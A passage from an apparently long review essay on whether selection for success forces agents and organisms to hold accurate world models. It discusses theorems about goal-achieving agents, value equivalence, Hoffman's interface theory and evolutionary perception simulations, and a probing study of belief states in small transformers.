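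The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of these sub-goals that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can deal with a faulty machine by completing a series of repair steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

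An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed at such a goal 60% of the time, an agent with failure rate 0.2 succeeds at least 48% of the time.

The proof estimates P from the agent's choices between two alternatives. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability P whenever a robot pushes it, and the robot's goal is to do either of these:

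- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The first button the robot presses rules out one alternative, so it shows which one the robot is pursuing. If P is 0.3, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice in ten pushes and a 35% chance of opening more than three times. The best possible robot therefore presses blue when k is 0, 1 or 2 and red when k is 3 or more. Someone who sees only these choices can infer that the door opens about 3 times in 10.

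The observer's estimate is less precise when the robot is less reliable. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can pursue the less likely alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, so the robot may switch to red when k is 2, 3 or 4. The estimate could then be anything from 20% to 40%.

Repeating the test for every transition gives a complete world model. Richens and colleagues prove that its errors satisfy

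|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

for any depth n greater than 1.

The bound comes from limiting how far the switch can lie from the expected number of successes, which is mP for m attempts. At the switching point, the chance of that many successes or fewer and the chance of that many or more must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, so the switch must be within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of mP. Dividing by m gives the error in P. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome, and the button adds another. The depth n is therefore 2m + 1, so m = (n − 1)/2.

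Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,001 has the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 101. The agent also doesn't have to be competent at every goal of depth n, since the proof uses only about n of them.

### Common and rare transitions

As P gets smaller, the error bound shrinks much more slowly than P does. The table shows this for a perfect agent (δ = 0) at depth 101, which allows 50 attempts. The last column gives the depth needed to limit the error to 14% of P.

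| True probability P | Largest error at depth 101 | Error relative to P | Depth for an error of 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 14% | 101 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% | about 900 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.4 times P | about 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 4.5 times P | about 100,000 |

Richens and colleagues likewise conclude from their formula that an imperfect agent, or one whose goals have limited depth, may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

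In the door test, a door that opens less than about 1.4% of the time will more likely than not stay shut for all 50 pushes. The best robot therefore bets on no openings, and it presses the same buttons whether P, the door's chance of opening, is 1%, 0.1% or zero. As a result, the method in the proof gives an estimate of zero for every sufficiently small probability. A different goal could still expose an error, for example by making the robot choose between this door and another that opens 0.5% of the time. The bound limits the error of one method of estimating probabilities from the agent's policy, and the agent may know more than this method reveals.

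Depth matters so much because repeating a small risk makes failure more likely. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of falling into a shaft each time it walks down a corridor, that a fall ruins the goal, and that a safe detour exists. An agent that ignores the shaft loses 0.1% of its successes on a goal that requires one trip down the corridor, and about 5% on a goal that requires 50. The theorem doesn't account for the severity of a failure, so a fatal fall counts the same as arriving in the wrong room.

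### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at depth 1, where all of the agent's goals concern the state it reaches immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better, because even a perfect agent's choices among these goals reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. If one lever delivers food 60% of the time and another 40%, it pulls the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2% and 0.1%.

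The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so anything the agent does is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out such an environment.

This result depends on goals that either succeed or fail. When some mistakes are worse than others, as they are for the mouse and the cat, even an immediate choice can reveal whether the probability is above or below a threshold, but no more than that. In the door test, changing k moves the threshold, so a series of choices can narrow the range in which the probability lies.

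### Recovering a model in a small environment

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on simulated agents. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. Ten agents learned from each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The goals were simpler than those in the proof. Each agent had to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures.

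With goals of depth 100, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for those with 10,000. Deeper goals barely reduced the error, which was still 0.031 at depth 600 for the most experienced agents.

This remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so each gets about 100 visits in 10,000 steps. A 20% probability estimated from 100 visits is typically off by about 0.03.

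Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for the selection argument, since no real system succeeds at everything.

However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that someone can recover a world model from an agent's choices, but not that training for success produces one in an agent that starts without one.

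### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions: that the agent never acts at random and that it always sees the current state.

The guarantee applies to an agent that acts at random only if its failure rate is below one half. A robot that tossed a fair coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, whatever P is, and its choices would reveal nothing about P. The guarantee is also looser for agents that act at random. For 50 attempts and a failure rate of zero, the largest error at P = 0.5 rises from 0.07 to 0.11. At P = 0.001 it rises from 0.0045 to 0.034, which is 34 times P.

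The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret because it covers even an environment in which all states look the same to the agent, which seems to leave the agent no way of learning anything. It can cover this case because the goals refer to the actual states, whether or not the agent can tell them apart. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door 50 times without knowing it. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start, and getting that right requires knowing P.

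Cifuentes notes that an agent doesn't need such knowledge if its goals refer only to what it can observe. He also warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Natural selection avoids the first problem because it depends on what really happens to an animal, including what the animal can't perceive, but it has the second because wandering uses up time and food.

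Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be much simpler. The agent can choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, instead of counting successes in every possible order, and the error still shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. This makes the theorem somewhat more relevant to animals. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have acquired world models because they had to solve simple either-or navigation tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death. But few animals' survival depends on a long run of identical outcomes, so supporting this suggestion requires a more natural set of goals that has the same effect.

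An agent may also see its current state but not know which of several environments it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an agent must keep in memory. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in two environments must have different memories in each when it reaches a state where they require incompatible actions. It doesn't need to distinguish environments that require the same actions, however different they are otherwise.

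Whether this requirement applies depends on how common the state is and how much a mistake costs. The agent's total shortfall has to be less than

½ × (chance of reaching the state) × (cost of the wrong action),

with a further reduction if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the wrong action costs 10 units and the agent falls 0.4 units short of the best possible result. If every near-optimal agent reaches the state at least half the time, the limit is 2.5 units, so the agent's memory must distinguish the two environments. If the guaranteed chance of reaching it is only 1%, the limit is 0.05 units, and the theorem no longer requires any distinction. Rarity thus weakens selection on success in much the same way as it weakens selection on predictions, and higher stakes can compensate.

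### Changed environments

The theorem on composite goals varies the goals but keeps the environment fixed. Richens and Everitt (2024) varied the environment instead. Richens and colleagues summarize the result as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what as well as what tends to follow what. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended this result to agents that make a sequence of decisions.

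Adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in one environment. Suppose the birds in a forest fall silent whenever a fox is near, and both happen within one time step. A model of transition probabilities records how often a fox and silence occur together, but not whether the fox silences the birds or the silence attracts the fox. As long as the forest stays the same, an agent can achieve any goal as well as possible without knowing which is true.

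If a disease then kills most of the birds, the forest is quiet all day. An agent that has the causal direction right expects no more foxes than before, while one that has it backwards expects foxes everywhere. Both agents would have been equally successful in the unchanged forest, since both had accurate transition probabilities. Selection can favour the correct causal model only if the environment has changed in relevant ways during selection, or the agents have had to cope with many different environments.

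### Models that are right only about value

Researchers have also studied how inaccurate a model can be without making an agent's decisions worse. The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) develops the principle that a model only needs to get these values right.

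Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Under the agent's current policy, room A is worth 10 units of future reward and room B is worth nothing, so the action is worth 5. A model that predicts the action will always lead to corridor C, which is also worth 5, gets the action's value right even though the predicted outcome never occurs.

The error appears when we consider more policies. Under another policy, room A might still be worth 10 and room B 0, but corridor C might be worth 8. The model would then assign the action a value of 8, although its true value is 5.

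Under the original definition, a model is value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a number to each state. For every policy and function in those sets, the model must correctly predict the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the function over the next states. Each function adds an equation that the transition probabilities must satisfy. If an action has 20 possible outcomes and the model has the rewards right, 19 suitably independent functions are enough to determine the true probabilities. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model remains.

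Proper value equivalence requires only that a model give every policy in a chosen set its true value. Even if the set includes every possible policy, the model can be completely wrong about things that don't affect value, such as how the background changes in a video game where it has no effect on the score. Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with a model that meets the requirement for every possible policy still produces an optimal policy. They also report earlier findings that a model with limited capacity can give better results when it is trained to get values right than when it is trained to capture the whole environment. A system with limited resources may therefore succeed because its model leaves out much of the world. Grimm and colleagues connect their theory to the training of MuZero, a game-playing program whose learned model other researchers have since measured.

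Value equivalence is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because the two results assume different scores. Grimm and colleagues fix one reward, so the model can be wrong about anything that never affects it. Richens and colleagues allow any state to be part of a goal, so nothing is irrelevant. For example, the game's background matters if the player might have to wait for the sky to turn red. The accuracy that selection requires therefore depends on how varied the goals are, and the same applies to perception when many tasks share one encoding.

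The range of policies also matters. Grimm and colleagues guarantee optimal planning only if the model gives the right value to every deterministic policy. The guarantee can fail if this requirement omits even one policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

An agent that learns from its own behaviour does not learn about many of the policies it could follow. For example, an animal that avoids an edible fruit can correctly model the value of everything it does and still be wrong about the fruit.

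### From success to representation

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they note that this doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. For example, a policy could be an enormous table that lists the best first action for every goal. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from the table, as from any other competent agent, although nothing in the table predicts what will happen next.

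A neural network's internal activity determines its actions, so the information must also be present in that activity. But the information could be spread across the network in a form that no part uses as a prediction. Determining whether any part does use it that way requires looking inside the network.

The method can also miss knowledge. An agent with an excellent model may plan badly and fail at many goals, in which case the theorem does not apply to it. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the method recovers that model even if it is wrong, so accurate recovery does not show whether the model is true.

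A larger limitation is that the theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at the relevant goals, and gives no reason to expect that gradient descent or natural selection will produce one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. No agent can therefore be guaranteed to succeed at long goals in an environment where such a model can't be learned.

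Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that a single failure rate for all goals is unrealistic. They consider imperfect agents that choose deterministically from the current state and the goal. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal makes such an agent do worse than that rate allows. One weak spot is enough, because a goal can make the agent depend on it repeatedly.

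They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For an agent that never fails on these goals, the error is at most 1/(2(n + 1)). At n = 100 this bound is about 0.005, which is only 1% of a transition probability of 0.5 but five times a transition probability of 0.001. Certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent against.

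Outside the certified transitions, behaviour is weak evidence of what the agent has learned. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. The poor performance could therefore come from planning well with this incorrect model or from planning badly with a correct one.

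Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference in a simulated maze with 625 states. The agent planned its route with a model it had built from limited experience. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took nearly the best route to both. When they placed a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

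Selection for average success could easily leave such an agent unchanged if few goals involve the pen and paper. Lu and colleagues suggest training agents hardest on the transitions that many long plans have to pass through. This could correct errors that ordinary training would leave, but only where someone already suspects a transition is important.

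## Models and simulations of evolved perception

Whereas the theorems about goals start with an agent that already succeeds, evolutionary simulations start with a population of simulated organisms that perceive their world in different ways, and selection determines which ones remain. In the best-known of these simulations, organisms that perceived only usefulness drove out organisms that perceived the world correctly, which seems to refute the idea that selection keeps representations accurate.

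### The interface theory of perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. An icon lets us open or delete a file without showing us what the file really is. According to his interface theory of perception, evolution gave us perceptions that lead to useful behaviour but need not resemble anything in the outside world.

Mark, Marion and Hoffman supported this theory in 2010 with computer simulations of evolutionary games. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) reports that agents responding only to fitness payoffs outcompeted those responding to the actual distribution of resources. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes Hoffman and his co-workers as concluding that accurate perceptions "can be driven to extinction" by strategies tuned to usefulness. According to *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), the 2010 model shows that agents will tune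 their perception to fitness if perception is resource-intensive.

An example shows why it matters that perception uses resources. Suppose a waterhole holds between 1 and 9 units of water, each amount equally likely, and an organism thrives on 4, 5 or 6 units but gains nothing from less or more. It has to choose between two waterholes and has the resources for only two percepts. If it perceives "little" (1 to 4) and "much" (5 to 9), it succeeds at best 37% of the time. If it perceives "suitable" (4 to 6) and "unsuitable", it succeeds whenever at least one waterhole is suitable, which is 56% of the time. An organism that perceived all nine amounts exactly would also succeed 56% of the time, so it would do worse than the "suitable" organism only if the extra percepts used resources.

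Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Less Information Pay?* that the 2010 results likewise depend on particular assumptions about payoffs and costs. They had hoped to reproduce some of the early simulations exactly but found no single software package that could do this.

### Fitness beats truth

In 2021, Prakash and colleagues, including Hoffman, published a theorem titled "Fitness beats truth". Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, describes the game it is based on. Two animals see the same set of territories and receive the same partial information about the food in each. Each animal chooses a territory, and if they choose the same one, one of them, picked at random, has to take its second choice. An animal must consume everything in its territory, so too much food can be as bad as too little.

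The animal with the truth strategy estimates the most likely amount of food in each territory and prefers the territory where this amount is closest to what it needs. The animal with the fitness strategy weights the payoff of each possible amount by its probability and prefers the territory with the highest average payoff.

Suppose both animals need 5 units, and the payoff is 10 for 5 units, 7 for 4 units, and 0 for 1 or 9 units. Territory A has a 40% chance of holding 5 units, a 30% chance of holding 1 and a 30% chance of holding 9. Territory B is certain to hold 4. The animal using the truth strategy chooses A, because A's most likely amount is exactly what it needs, and gets an average payoff of 4. The animal using the fitness strategy chooses B and gets a payoff of 7.

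Prakash and colleagues proved that the fitness strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction. Worden says that this always happens in their game, while Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, says that the result holds "generically", which allows exceptions for some payoffs. For example, the two strategies earn the same payoff when they always choose the same territory.

Both animals in this game start from the same correct probabilities. The truth strategy keeps only the most likely amount, so the winner uses more of its sensory information. The winner also needs the probabilities to be right. If it believed that A had an 80% chance of holding 5 units, it would expect a payoff of at least 8 there, choose A and earn only 4. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that selection favours miscalibrated estimates. It does count against structural accuracy, because an animal could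 estimate an average payoff directly from sense data without representing the amount of food.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness, and says it gives no guidance on how to find the features that matter. The charge of circularity seems right about the contest itself, because a strategy that by definition maximizes average payoff can't lose on average payoff. In another 2020 paper, Prakash and colleagues took up the separate question of whether such a strategy also preserves the world's structure.

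"Fact, Fiction, and Fitness" (Prakash et al., 2020) considers four kinds of mathematical structure, including order and the cycles it uses to model properties of space and time. For each, it proves that a payoff function almost never preserves the structure when the number of states is large. For example, if all payoffs differ and every ranking is equally likely, the chance that each larger amount of a resource has a higher payoff is 1 in 120 for five amounts and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. But payoffs in nature aren't assigned at random, and an animal may need to represent structure that the payoffs from a single task don't preserve.

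### Replies to the theorem

Anderson (2015) objected that Hoffman and his colleagues considered only adaptation over evolutionary time. An animal also has to keep its body in balance from hour to hour. Suppose it thrives at a salt level of 5 and does equally badly at 3 and 7. If its percept reflects only the payoff, 3 and 7 feel the same, so the animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether to eat salt or avoid it. In a passage that Dalla Riva quotes, Anderson concluded that perception "needs to track resources monotonically", meaning that the percept should always rise as the resource increases.

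A defender of the interface theory could answer that eating salt helps at level 3 and harms at level 7, so a percept tuned to that payoff would distinguish the two levels. This seems correct, but a defender who says this abandons much of the original claim, because percepts that reflect the payoffs of many different actions must preserve much of the world's structure.

Martínez (2019) offered what his title calls a family of counterexamples to the interface theory. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues describe them as cases in which information is useful only when an organism combines several signals. For example, suppose that red berries are edible when soft, green berries are edible when hard, all others are poisonous, and the four combinations are equally common. Neither colour nor firmness alone then predicts whether a berry is edible. If each sense kept only the information that was useful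 by itself, the animal would lose both. To eat well, it must see colour and feel firmness correctly, unless it has a single sense that detects edibility directly.

Worden's own reply is that the choice in the theorem's game is simple. An animal decides only which territory it prefers, and a short cut can easily produce the same decision as a detailed model. Like Nanay, he thinks that guiding movement requires more accuracy, because moving a limb takes a long sequence of graded muscular forces that all depend on the same layout of space. He concludes that for spatial vision, "fitness needs truth".

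Worden estimates the selection pressure on a choice by multiplying how often it arises in a lifetime by how much harm a wrong choice does. Frequency and stakes play the same role in the half-life formula. Animals use spatial perception at every waking moment, and the geometry of space has not changed in the more than 500 million years that they have needed to perceive it. The look and habits of particular things change whenever a species moves to a new habitat, so he expects animals to perceive these less accurately than space. He also accepts that short cuts can last indefinitely where errors are rare or do little harm. For example, male jewel beetles mistake beer bottles for mates, but this does them little harm if bottles are rare in the wild.

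Worden's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He relies partly on informal observations, such as how precisely a tiny insect lands on an uneven surface. His own computer model suggests that memory errors of the size he expects from neurons would badly degrade an animal's spatial model. He infers that brains must store spatial information in some kind of wave, which is an unconventional idea. Animals' spatial models could instead be less accurate than he thinks.

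### One perceptual system for many tasks

Berke and colleagues (2022) tested the interface theory with simulated organisms that performed many tasks with one perceptual system, which didn't adjust to the task at hand. A primate that looks for fruit also has to avoid predators, find its way, choose mates and watch its companions. Perception tuned to fruit may merge states that the primate needs to distinguish when a predator is near. According to Dalla Riva, the fittest organisms in these simulations had accurate perception. Berke and colleagues offered no proof and called for mathematical models to explain the result.

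Dalla Riva's version of this set-up has a world with 11 states, organisms with only two percepts, and payoffs that follow a family of smooth curves called beta functions. With two percepts for 11 states, no organism can be fully accurate, so selection can only improve how the organism divides the states between the two percepts. He ran it for 5,000 generations with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks in each generation. In all four cases, the average error fell and settled near 0.08, close to the lowest that two percepts allow.

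One task per generation worked as well as 1,000. Each generation faced a newly drawn task, so even the populations given one task at a time met thousands in total. Having fewer tasks per generation mainly made selection noisier.

Hoffman and Singh considered organisms with many tasks in 2012, ten years before Berke's simulations. They conjectured that more tasks would not make perception more accurate, because they saw "no principled reason" why capturing as much as possible about fitness should also capture as much as possible about the truth. They added that the question would stay open until someone developed detailed mathematical models.

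Agents that face a variety of tasks may still keep some kinds of useful error. *Evolving useful delusions* describes simulated agents that act selfishly on mistaken beliefs about their payoffs and end up cooperating. This happens in less competitive environments, where an agent that suddenly perceived its payoffs correctly could exploit its neighbours and gain fitness, at least in the short term. The misperception benefits the group, and the paper suggests that an individual's interface may serve society as well as the individual.

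### The cost of merging two states

Dalla Riva's 2026 paper presents the kind of mathematical model that both Hoffman and Berke had asked for. The model assumes that perception stays fixed while the organism's use of its percepts can vary from task to task. The main result is that selection preserves the distinctions an organism's tasks require, and the paper also gives a measure of how much each distinction is worth. The paper is a single-author preprint, so other researchers may yet find problems with it.

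A task assigns a number f to each state of the world, such as the amount of food an organism would find there. The task distance between states 1 and 2 is

σ² = average over tasks of (f₁ − f₂)²,

where tasks count for more if they are more frequent or have larger effects on fitness. If two states differ by 3 in half of the tasks and don't differ in the rest, σ² is 4.5. It is zero only if the difference between the states never matters.

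An organism that has one percept for both states must use one estimate for both. The best estimate is the average of f₁ and f₂, weighted by how common the states are. If the states have frequencies π₁ and π₂, using this estimate adds an expected squared error of π₁π₂(f₁ − f₂)²/(π₁ + π₂). Averaging over all tasks gives the cost of merging the two states:

π₁π₂σ² / (π₁ + π₂).

Suppose an organism has only two percepts for three states with frequencies 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, so it has to merge two of the states. If σ² is the same for every pair, merging the two common states causes a loss of about 0.24σ², while merging the rare state with either common one causes a loss of about 0.001σ². Selection therefore favours organisms that can't tell the rare state from a common one.

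For the rare state to have a percept of its own, its σ² from each of the common states must be about 240 times the σ² between the common states. Because σ² is a squared difference, the rare state's values must differ about 15 times as much as the common states' values do if the distinction matters in every task, and about 155 times as much if it matters in only one task in 100. A deadly snake could easily meet this requirement, but a rare plant that is slightly more nutritious than grass would not.

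A third percept would let the organism distinguish all three states, and selection would favour doing so even if σ² were tiny. But the advantage of keeping the rare state separate would still be only about 0.001σ², and mutation constantly produces organisms that have lost the distinction.

Dalla Riva simulated this conflict between selection and mutation with 11 states, 11 percepts and populations of 500. He used six families of tasks, which differed mainly in how small the σ² of the closest pair of states was. After 5,000 generations, the share of organisms that distinguished all 11 states was as follows:

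| Smallest σ² between two states | Organisms that distinguish every state |
|---|---|
| about 1.0 | about 65% |
| about 0.22 | about 15% |
| 0.05 or less (four families) | near zero |

Only about 0.014% of randomly chosen encodings would distinguish all 11 states, so selection had a large effect in the first two families. The outcome depended on whether the tasks gave every distinction enough weight, and changing the number of tasks per generation made almost no difference.

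The populations with the lowest average error were among those that distinguished the fewest states. They had merged only states that were nearly equivalent for their tasks, which reduced their performance very little. In the family with the largest distances, every merger greatly reduced the performance of the minority of organisms with harmful mutations. Average performance can therefore be a poor guide to how many states of the world a population distinguishes.

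Organisms also need more experience before selection can favor those that distinguish rare states. Dalla Riva gives a number of tasks per generation sufficient for accurate encodings to reliably outscore all others. This number grows as the inverse fourth power of the rarest state's frequency, so making that state ten times rarer multiplies the number by 10,000. He describes this as a worst-case bound, and organisms could need far fewer tasks.

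The model explains why the two sides of the debate reached different results. With one task and few percepts, the best encoding can be a poor guide to everything outside that task, whereas with many tasks it has to preserve whatever any of them requires, as far as the number of percepts allows. But Dalla Riva also notes that if a task's values vary continuously, even one task almost certainly gives every state a different value, so an organism with enough percepts would preserve every distinction. The success of fitness-tuned perception therefore depends on the number of tasks and on either a shortage of percepts or states with exactly the same payoff.

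His model also scores organisms on their estimates, whereas natural selection acts on their behavior. An organism that can't tell a patch of grass with 10 units of food from one with 12 scores lower in the model even if it should always treat them alike, so the model may overestimate how many distinctions natural selection preserves. That number also depends on the assumption that perception is fixed, since an animal that could retune its senses for each task would need fewer distinctions at any one time.

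### When perception has a price

Dalla Riva treats the number of percepts as given. Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, instead ask how much information an organism's perception should keep. They add the average penalty for confusing one state with another to a penalty for the information kept, measured in bits, and minimize the total. The penalty for mistaking a tiger for a bush is high, but there is almost none for mistaking it for a lion.

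They found that an organism that tolerates small errors can ignore most of a complicated world. In simulations with randomly drawn penalties for confusing one state with another, a few dozen percepts could stand for hundreds of states while keeping the penalty to 1% of that from random guessing. For one common distribution of penalties, this level of error never takes more than 6.6 bits, or about 100 percepts, however many states the world has. Harmless confusions become more numerous as the number of states grows, so the organism can keep grouping similar states together. The severity of the worst confusions makes no difference because the organism can avoid them.

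If every confusion between states carries at least some minimum penalty, an organism that keeps its average penalty below that minimum needs much more information, and the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Marzen and DeDeo conclude that evolution in an increasingly complex world should push organisms towards the point where they can only just make the finest distinctions. More efficient brains allow greater accuracy, but the growing number of states makes that accuracy harder to maintain.

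Marzen and DeDeo assume that all states are equally common. If some states were rarer than others, the average error could be low despite a harmful confusion about a rare state.

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues examined how information relates to success in a world small enough to check completely. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which can be grouped into percepts in 15 ways. The three tasks are to name the left digit, name the right digit, and say whether the digits differ.

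A representation with less information about the world can be better for a particular task. Suppose the world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the left digit. A representation that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 keeps one bit and allows a correct answer every time. One that groups 00 with 10 and keeps 01 and 11 separate retains 1.5 bits on average but allows only 75% accuracy, because 00 and 10 have different left digits.

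However, simply discarding information never helped, because an organism can always ignore a distinction. One representation is finer than another if it keeps all the same distinctions and adds at least one more. Across all 135 single-task comparisons between a representation and a finer one, the finer one allowed higher accuracy 90 times and equal accuracy 45 times. When all pairs of representations were compared, across single tasks and combinations of tasks, the one with more information did better in 296 cases and the one with less did better in 60.

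Even an organism whose representation distinguished all four states did worse on a new task when it kept the rule for action that had been best for its old task. The representation contained the information needed for the new task, but the organism had to learn a different rule for using that information.

These results suggest that the advantage of fitness-tuned perception comes from keeping the right distinctions when an organism can't keep them all, or from saving the resources that unnecessary ones would use. In one of the paper's examples, an organism that can't distinguish any states gets the left digit right half the time. Recognizing the state 11 takes about 0.81 bits and raises its accuracy to 75%. This is worthwhile as long as the penalty per bit is less than about 0.31 units, where one unit is the value of going from 0% to 100% accuracy.

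All four states are equally common in this model. Suppose instead that only one case in 1,000 requires a different action. Recognizing it raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, 1/250 of the earlier benefit. It also takes only about 0.011 bits, because the percept is nearly always the same, so it is still worthwhile with a penalty of up to about 0.09 units per bit. If the penalty is instead a fixed amount for each percept, perhaps because each needs its own nerve cells, the highest worthwhile penalty falls from 0.25 units to 0.001. Rare distinctions are thus much more vulnerable to a fixed penalty than to one that depends on how much information perception carries.

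### Evolved responses to unseen environments

Selection can't directly correct errors about situations that no organism has met. Accuracy in those situations has to come from a regularity they share with familiar ones. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) ask when natural selection finds such regularities and when it produces "quick fixes" that suit only the present environment.

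Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (2019), simulated one version of this problem. Each organism receives a cue C from its environment and develops a trait

P = a + bC,

where a is a baseline and b determines how strongly the organism responds to the cue. There are ten environments, each with its own cue, and the ideal trait value in each is 6 − 2C. An organism with a = 6 and b = −2 therefore has the ideal trait in all ten.

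Natural selection works against this general solution in any single environment, because responding to cues itself reduces fitness. When the cue is 1, the ideal trait value is 4. An organism with a = 6 and b = −2 has this value, but so does one with a = 4 and b = 0, which doesn't respond to cues. Under the simulation's fitness formula, the responsive organism has on average about 61% as many offspring as the unresponsive one.

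When the environment changed only every 4,000 generations, populations of 1,000 did not keep the general solution. After each change, they first approached the new ideal by adjusting both the baseline and the response, and their fit to the other environments also improved. Once they reached the ideal, selection removed the response, which carried a fitness penalty, and their fit to the other environments worsened again.

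When the environment changed every generation, the populations evolved the general solution, even though each organism experienced only one environment. They also evolved it, much more slowly, when the environment changed every 4,000 generations and mutations were typically 100 times smaller. In both cases, the population changed too little in one environment to lose what it had gained in the others. Rago and colleagues compare this to a low learning rate in machine learning, where small steps keep a system from fitting the latest example too closely.

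Rago and colleagues repeated the simulations with a single genotype, which kept a mutation only if it improved fitness in the current environment. The results were nearly the same, which suggests that the original results did not depend on several genetic lineages surviving long enough for selection to favor those that did best across environments.

The slow rate of change was necessary only because responding to cues carried a fitness penalty. Without that penalty, selection would not have removed the response, and the population would eventually have evolved the general solution anyway. Studies of real organisms have mostly failed to find such penalties, but Rago and colleagues point out that unreliable cues or limits on how much an organism can change would create a similar conflict.

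They infer that the evolved organisms would also suit environments their ancestors had never met, as long as the same relation between cue and ideal trait held there. However, the simulations scored organisms only on the ten environments in the set. A direct test would hold back some environments, as *How to fit in* does with simulated cells. It evolves their gene networks on a random subset of the possible environments, then tests them on the rest.

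The organisms' simple form also made generalization easier. Each had only a baseline and a response to adjust, so one that suited all ten environments must have matched the line they lie on. A more complex organism could evolve ten separate responses with no rule connecting them. Even the right rule may fail outside the range in which it evolved. At a cue of 5, for example, the evolved organism would develop a trait value of −4. If the ideal value levelled off at 0 for high cues, the organism would be wrong by 4 units, and selection could not have corrected the error because its ancestors never encountered such cues.

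## Experiments on trained networks

Trained networks have far more parameters than the organisms that Rago and colleagues simulated, so a good score is weaker evidence that a network has learned the right rule. Researchers can find out what it has learned by examining its internal activity or by testing it in situations that were rare or absent during training.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

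In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences of symbols. They chose the processes that generated the sequences, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe at each point and look for that belief inside the network.

One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who joins at an unknown step and reads 01 can tell that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. For an observer who reads 10, either digit is equally likely to be the random one. The next digit is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the one after that is a 1 with 75% probability. The two observers should therefore make the same forecast for the next digit while holding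 different beliefs about where the process is in its cycle.

In general, the ideal observer has a probability for each hidden state and updates it by Bayes' rule. If η is the row of probabilities, and T(x) is the table of probabilities that the process emits x while moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

To measure the match, Shai and colleagues recorded the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce) and the correct belief for every possible input. They fitted a linear regression, which estimates each belief probability as a weighted sum of the activations. For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs form a fractal. The regression turned the network's 64 activations at each position into almost the same fractal.

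A regression on 64 variables can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several checks. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression could only place every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal was missing at the start of training and appeared gradually as the network's predictions improved.

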